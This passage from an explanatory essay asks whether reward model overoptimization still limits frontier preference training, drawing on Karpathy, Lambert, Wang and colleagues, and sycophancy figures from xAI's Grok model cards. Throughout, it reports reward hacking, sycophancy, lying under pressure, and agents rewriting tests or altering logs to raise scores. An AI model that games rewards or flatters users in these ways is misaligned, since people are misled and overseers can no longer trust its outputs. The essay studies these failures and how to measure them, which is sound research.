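A further difficulty is that a reward model can be accurate on typical responses and still badly overrate a few rare ones. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse this case for a language model judge. If a faulty kind of response starts with probability ε and the judge scores it γ points above a good one, optimization of strength k changes its odds to

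ε/(1 − ε) × exp(kγ)

For example, suppose one response in 1,000 has the fault and kγ is 10. After training, about 96% of responses have it. An expert who reviewed 200 typical responses before training would have had an 82% chance of seeing no example of it.

Researchers working at the medical software company Abridge AI propose a way to choose which responses experts label. Their method samples from the policy that training against the current judge would produce, giving extra weight to that policy's rarer responses. The developer uses the experts' labels to correct the judge, then trains the final policy. In experiments on clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task, this mitigated reward hacking, whereas correcting the judge with typical responses did not. The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the experts' opinion, which a developer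 usually can't verify in advance.

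## 2025–2026: Whether the problem still limits frontier training

Sword Health's counselling policy got worse within 200 steps, but it was a fine-tuned open model with a reward model trained on about 30,000 examples. The companies that build the largest models can train bigger reward models and collect far more comparisons, and opinions differ on how much overoptimization still limits them. Some researchers argue that it limits how long anyone can usefully train on preferences. Others think larger reward models, fresh data and monitoring keep it under control. A third view is that it matters less now because developers do much of their reinforcement learning with tests and answer checks, which policies exploit in different ways.

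These opinions can all be partly right. If most of a model's improvement comes from other stages of training, a reward model could severely limit preference training without mattering much to the developer. Lambert, for example, has made statements that support each opinion.

### The case that learned rewards cap preference training

Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, made a well-known version of this argument in August 2024. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), he called the reward model "just a vibe check" that gives high scores to whatever raters seem to like. He said developers can't run RLHF for very long because the policy quickly learns to game that score.

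Karpathy compared this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself and was rewarded for winning. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM* describes how he imagined training it with RLHF instead. People would compare board positions about 100,000 times, and a reward model would learn to imitate their choices. The program would then learn to reach positions that look good to people, whether or not those positions win games.

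Karpathy's longer text, *RLHF is just barely RL*, describes how such training fails. A policy may start answering many prompts with "The the the the the the", which the reward model rates as excellent because its training data contained nothing like it. Adding these bad answers to the reward model's training data removes that exploit, but the policy learns another. Karpathy put the practical limit at a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Meta's PPO runs for Llama 2-Chat and the preference stage of DeepSeek-R1 both fall within that range, although the range is wide and the number of responses per step can vary.

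He gave no measurements, and part of his argument is now out of date. He said that nobody had convincingly demonstrated reinforcement learning on actual rewards for a language model in an open domain at scale, and he listed tasks that seemed to have no objective reward, such as telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. Developers can now reward a rewritten program for passing tests, but they still have no such check for a joke.

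Lambert makes a similar argument in his 2026 textbook, where he calls overoptimization a problem that RLHF "can never fully solve", because the reward is itself a learned model. In *Lecture 9* of an accompanying course, he puts it more strongly: "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it." But this doesn't establish that overoptimization limits a production run. A policy might need a million steps to break a good reward model, and the developer might stop after a thousand for other reasons.

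Sword Health's experiment shows a decline at a realistic length of training, but only for one company's reward model. Some of the academic evidence has become less certain. *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans* re-examines the study by Wen and others in which evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. It argues that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, which may explain a significant portion of the findings. If so, the study is weaker evidence than it seemed of how a sound pipeline behaves.

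### The case that developers keep it under control

Lambert also says developers can reduce overoptimization by using a larger policy, which can gain more reward while staying closer to its starting point, by combining reward models, or by changing the optimizer. In his lecture, he notes that in Gao and colleagues' experiments, performance declined later and more gently with larger reward models. He concludes that RLHF earned its bad reputation through failures of style, but that the same tools, used carefully, are now central to training.

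His examples include Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its preference stage improved mathematics, coding and instruction following as well as conversation, so preference training can improve conversation without weakening other skills. However, that stage used DPO, so it provides little evidence of how far a developer can safely optimize against a reward model. Meta's report that it saw no divergence while training Llama 2-Chat is more relevant, but Meta published no curves to support it.

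Wang and colleagues doubt that fresh data is a lasting solution. Their "proxy compression hypothesis" attributes reward hacking to using a simple score in place of complicated human goals, optimizing hard for that score, and the policy and its evaluator adapting to each other. Because the score leaves out so much, very different responses, such as a valid proof and an invented one, can earn the same reward. Retraining will teach the reward model to distinguish them only if the people or models supplying the new labels can tell them apart. Otherwise, the policy and the reward model may end up with the same blind spot.

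The hypothesis also implies that the problem should get worse as models become more capable, since a stronger policy is better at finding flaws in the evaluator. But the evaluator may improve too, and a developer that uses its strongest model as a judge improves both at once. The hypothesis is useful for organizing known cases, but it doesn't predict whether the policy or the evaluator will improve faster.

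### Grok's sycophancy before and after a new penalty

xAI's Grok models provide a more concrete test of whether developers can keep such faults under control. The company released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. In its announcement, xAI said it had used the same large-scale reinforcement learning infrastructure as for Grok 4 to improve the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. No program can check these qualities, so it used advanced reasoning models as reward models. The two versions of Grok 4.1 took the top places on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*.

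Sycophancy rose sharply on xAI's test, which comes from Sharma and colleagues' study and has the user suggest a wrong answer. For example, a user asks for the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate and guesses nitrogen, when the answer is hydrogen. The table combines results from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Accepts a wrong suggestion | Answer depends on the user's opinion | Lies under pressure |
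|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 7% | 36% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 19% | – | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 23% | – | 46% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 4% | 35% | 27% |
| Grok 4.20, multiple agents | 3% | 38% | – |

The Decoder suggested that greater empathy might come with greater sycophancy. xAI's model card gives no cause for the increase in sycophancy. It lists human feedback, verifiable rewards and model-based graders among the training signals, so the style rewards are only one possible cause. The timing makes them a plausible one, but the card reports no results for a version of Grok 4.1 trained without them.

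Oddly, xAI also says in the card that training Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic worked. This could be true if xAI is comparing it with an earlier checkpoint of the same model that was even more sycophantic.

xAI says it trained Grok 4.20, released in April 2026, with a penalty for unwanted behaviour. A language model rated the severity of the behaviour, and the response lost reward accordingly. The penalty applied in tasks designed to provoke the behaviour and in other training tasks. Grok 4.20 accepted wrong suggestions less often than Grok 4 or Grok 4.1. In an automated audit, it validated users' persistent delusions in 2% of scenarios, compared with 4% for Grok 4 and 8% for Grok 4.1. xAI links that improvement to its training against sycophancy.

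The results on opinions are less encouraging, with Grok 4.20 about as inconsistent as Grok 4. xAI tests this by creating two versions of a real conversation in which the user holds opposite beliefs, such as that aliens are or aren't real, and measuring how often the model's two answers differ substantially. Some of these differences are probably harmless, since a good answer may respond to what the user believes. But the penalty may also have taught the model to stand firm on questions with a known answer without making it much more consistent on matters of opinion.

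xAI's tests revealed a fault, and less than five months later the company released a model that had largely overcome it on one measure. This supports the claim that developers can manage such problems. But xAI had published the higher sycophancy rate on the day it released Grok 4.1, so measuring the fault did not keep it from users. Nor does the penalty's success reveal where the fault came from. A penalty can suppress a habit learned from example answers just as well as one learned from a reward model.

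Later figures are hard to compare with these. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, reports a sycophancy rate of 0.04% on an internal test, up from 0.01% for Grok 4.5. Rates this low leave almost no room to detect an improvement, and the difference from Grok 4.20's 4% may mostly reflect a different test. The dishonesty rate also rose, from 0.67% to 1.90%, on a version of the earlier honesty test that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. Without an account of what changed in training, neither increase is strong evidence about rewards.

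OpenAI had used a similar remedy for GPT-5, adding a sycophancy score to the reward. Both companies measured a known fault and trained against the measurement. This can work even if the rest of the reward becomes no more accurate, but someone has to notice the fault first.

### When the reward is a test

According to Lambert, preference training mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure, and improves ability less. Reward model overoptimization would therefore affect one part of a longer training process.

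Published descriptions of training are consistent with this. According to xAI, Grok 4.6's reinforcement learning on agent tasks covered office work, general coding, web development, computer-aided design and speeding up low-level code. A program can check at least part of the result in many of these tasks. But xAI doesn't say how it scored each one, and a model may still have judged the appearance of a website or the quality of a memo.

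Replacing reward models with tests does not end reward hacking. Lambert says that models now exploit graders, tests and tools instead of solving the task. After reasoning models had become common, The Decoder reported that Karpathy was still sceptical of reward functions in reinforcement learning, calling them "super sus" because they are easy to game and poorly suited to teaching intellectual problem solving. He nevertheless saw reinforcement learning as an improvement on supervised fine-tuning.

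Wang and colleagues point out that people often assume verifiable rewards are robust, even though these rewards check only a narrow result. Their survey sorts exploits by what the policy takes advantage of, which helps identify the cases that are evidence about learned reward models.

| What the policy exploits | Example | Evidence of reward model overoptimization? |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | Padding or flattery | Yes, if a learned reward model favours them and quality falls |
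| Shortcuts in reasoning | A correct guess with invented working | Not if a program checked only the answer |
| The evaluator's weaknesses | An error hidden from a judge | Only if the judge is a learned reward model |
| The surrounding system | Rewritten tests or altered logs | No |

An evaluation normally doesn't train the model, so when an agent tampers with the scorer, the score it raises is not the reward that shaped its behaviour. The agent may have learned to tamper from earlier training on tests, or from some other source. The incident alone can't show that a reward model misjudged people's preferences. Similarly, a developer's decision to shelve a model over safety is evidence of overoptimization only if the developer traces the fault to a learned reward.

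Anthropic's system cards also cover reward hacking and sycophancy separately. In 2025, Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for reward hacking, among other specific risks. Its assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 covered sycophancy and found low rates of undesirable behaviour overall, and its 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 covered reward hacking. A low rate of cheating on tests is reassuring about the finished model, but it doesn't show whether a preference reward was accurate during training, since a model that doesn't cheat on unit tests could still flatter its users.

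The term "reward hacking" can be misleading outside training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic's discussion of a benchmark in which the model helped a customer by finding an unexpected way around a rule. Anthropic said that finding clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The benchmark marked the response as a failure, so the workaround lowered the model's score. It may reveal a tendency that Anthropic wants to prevent, but the model didn't gain reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

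### What a binding constraint would look like

Economists call a constraint binding when relaxing it would change the outcome. A reward model is a binding constraint on preference training if further training would improve the policy with a more accurate reward model but not with the current one.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), can illustrate this. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a larger reward model has a smaller β. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at

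d = exp(α/β − 1)

If α is 1 and β is 0.30, quality peaks when d is about 10. Reducing β to 0.25 moves the peak to about 20. The table uses these values to compare a developer that normally stops near the first peak with one that stops much earlier.

| Usual stopping point | Reward model | Quality at that point | Quality at twice the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 10 | Present (β = 0.30) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
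| d = 10 | Better (β = 0.25) | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| d = 3 | Present (β = 0.30) | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| d = 3 | Better (β = 0.25) | 2.2 | 3.3 |

The reward model limits the developer that stops at 10, because further training would help only after the reward model improves. The developer that stops at 3 could train further with its current reward model, so it must be stopping for some other reason, perhaps cost or the loss of other skills.

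The better reward model produces a better policy in every comparison, including those where overoptimization doesn't limit the length of training. A developer that improves its policy by switching reward models has therefore not shown that the old one limited how long it could train. To show that, it would also have to train for longer with each reward model.

Longer training on a preference reward might not help. The policy may already have learned most of what people want from its style, or the extra training may harm its coding more than it improves its conversation. In either case, even a perfect reward would not justify a longer stage.

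### What design choices can and cannot show

Developers' training choices provide indirect evidence. Because of concern about reward hacking, DeepSeek kept preference training short for R1, and Amazon researchers made it the last stage for Rufus-Air. Both teams evidently expected longer or earlier preference training to do harm, but their choices don't show that a better reward model would have made a longer stage worthwhile.

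Preference training can also be short because it achieved its purpose quickly. Developers often start it with a capable model that needs only modest changes in tone, while learning to complete long tasks may require much more practice. The number of steps does not show which explanation is correct. The share of reinforcement learning that uses learned rewards does not show this either, because it would fall if a developer added more coding tasks and left preference training unchanged. xAI names the types of reward it used for Grok 4.1 but does not give the share of training that used each one.

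The evidence on KL penalties is similarly ambiguous. Lambert calls them the main way to control overoptimization in practice. He writes in his textbook that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, though the policy may need more steps to reach that divergence. Gao and colleagues found no such benefit in their experiments.

Even a developer with a flawless reward model might want to limit KL divergence, to help the model keep its earlier skills. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and others in which a model's loss of those skills closely tracked its KL divergence from its starting point, with an R² of 0.96. The researchers measured the divergence on the new task, so it predicted forgetting even without data from the earlier tasks.

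The choice of which checkpoint to release can be more revealing. Lambert reports that the team behind Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, released a checkpoint with stronger mathematics, coding and reasoning scores instead of one that did best on conversation tests judged by a language model. Preference scores could evidently have gone higher, but the team was unwilling to give up those other scores for them and may also have doubted the judge.

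Meta's Llama 4 is a related case. At its launch in April 2025, an experimental chat version ranked second on Chatbot Arena. Lambert describes that version's answers as long, full of emojis and relentlessly enthusiastic, and says Meta had tuned it for the site's voters. The version Meta released behaved quite differently and later ranked far lower. The voters apparently liked the tuned version, so this is not a case of raters disliking what a reward model favoured. If Meta held that version back because it was worse to use, the obstacle was a difference between what raters preferred and what Meta wanted, not an inaccurate reward model.

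### A measurement that would decide the question

Outsiders usually can't see which checkpoints a developer rejected, how long it trained before choosing one, or how humans rated them. The Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 cards, for instance, compare finished models and don't plot reward against human preference. The same results could come from a reward model that was still reliable when training stopped or from one that failed shortly after the chosen checkpoint.

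A developer could find out whether learned rewards limit its own preference training by training four policies from the same checkpoint on the same prompts. With its current reward model, it would train one policy to the usual stopping point and another for twice as long. It would then repeat both runs with a better reward model, such as a larger one trained on fresh comparisons of recent responses. If the longer run helped only with the better reward model, the current reward model would be limiting training. If it helped with both, the usual stopping point would come before the reward model became a limit.

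People who had not labelled the training data should compare the responses without knowing which policy produced them. Experts would also need to check a sample for errors and flattery, since ordinary raters might approve of both. Benchmarks for coding and other skills would show whether longer preference training had weakened those skills.

The ratings need not be prohibitively expensive, and would probably cost a large developer less than the extra training runs. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,400 independent comparisons. Testing each of the other three policies against the usual one would therefore take about 7,200 comparisons, or 120 hours at one minute each. Even at ten minutes each, the time WebGPT's labelers needed, the total would be 1,200 hours, a third of what that project spent on comparisons.

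To learn how much the limit matters to the whole model, the developer would also need to take the models from both the usual and the longer preference stage through the rest of its pipeline and compare the finished models on users' actual tasks. A large gain in conversation might matter little to a programmer but a great deal to someone who uses the same model for advice.
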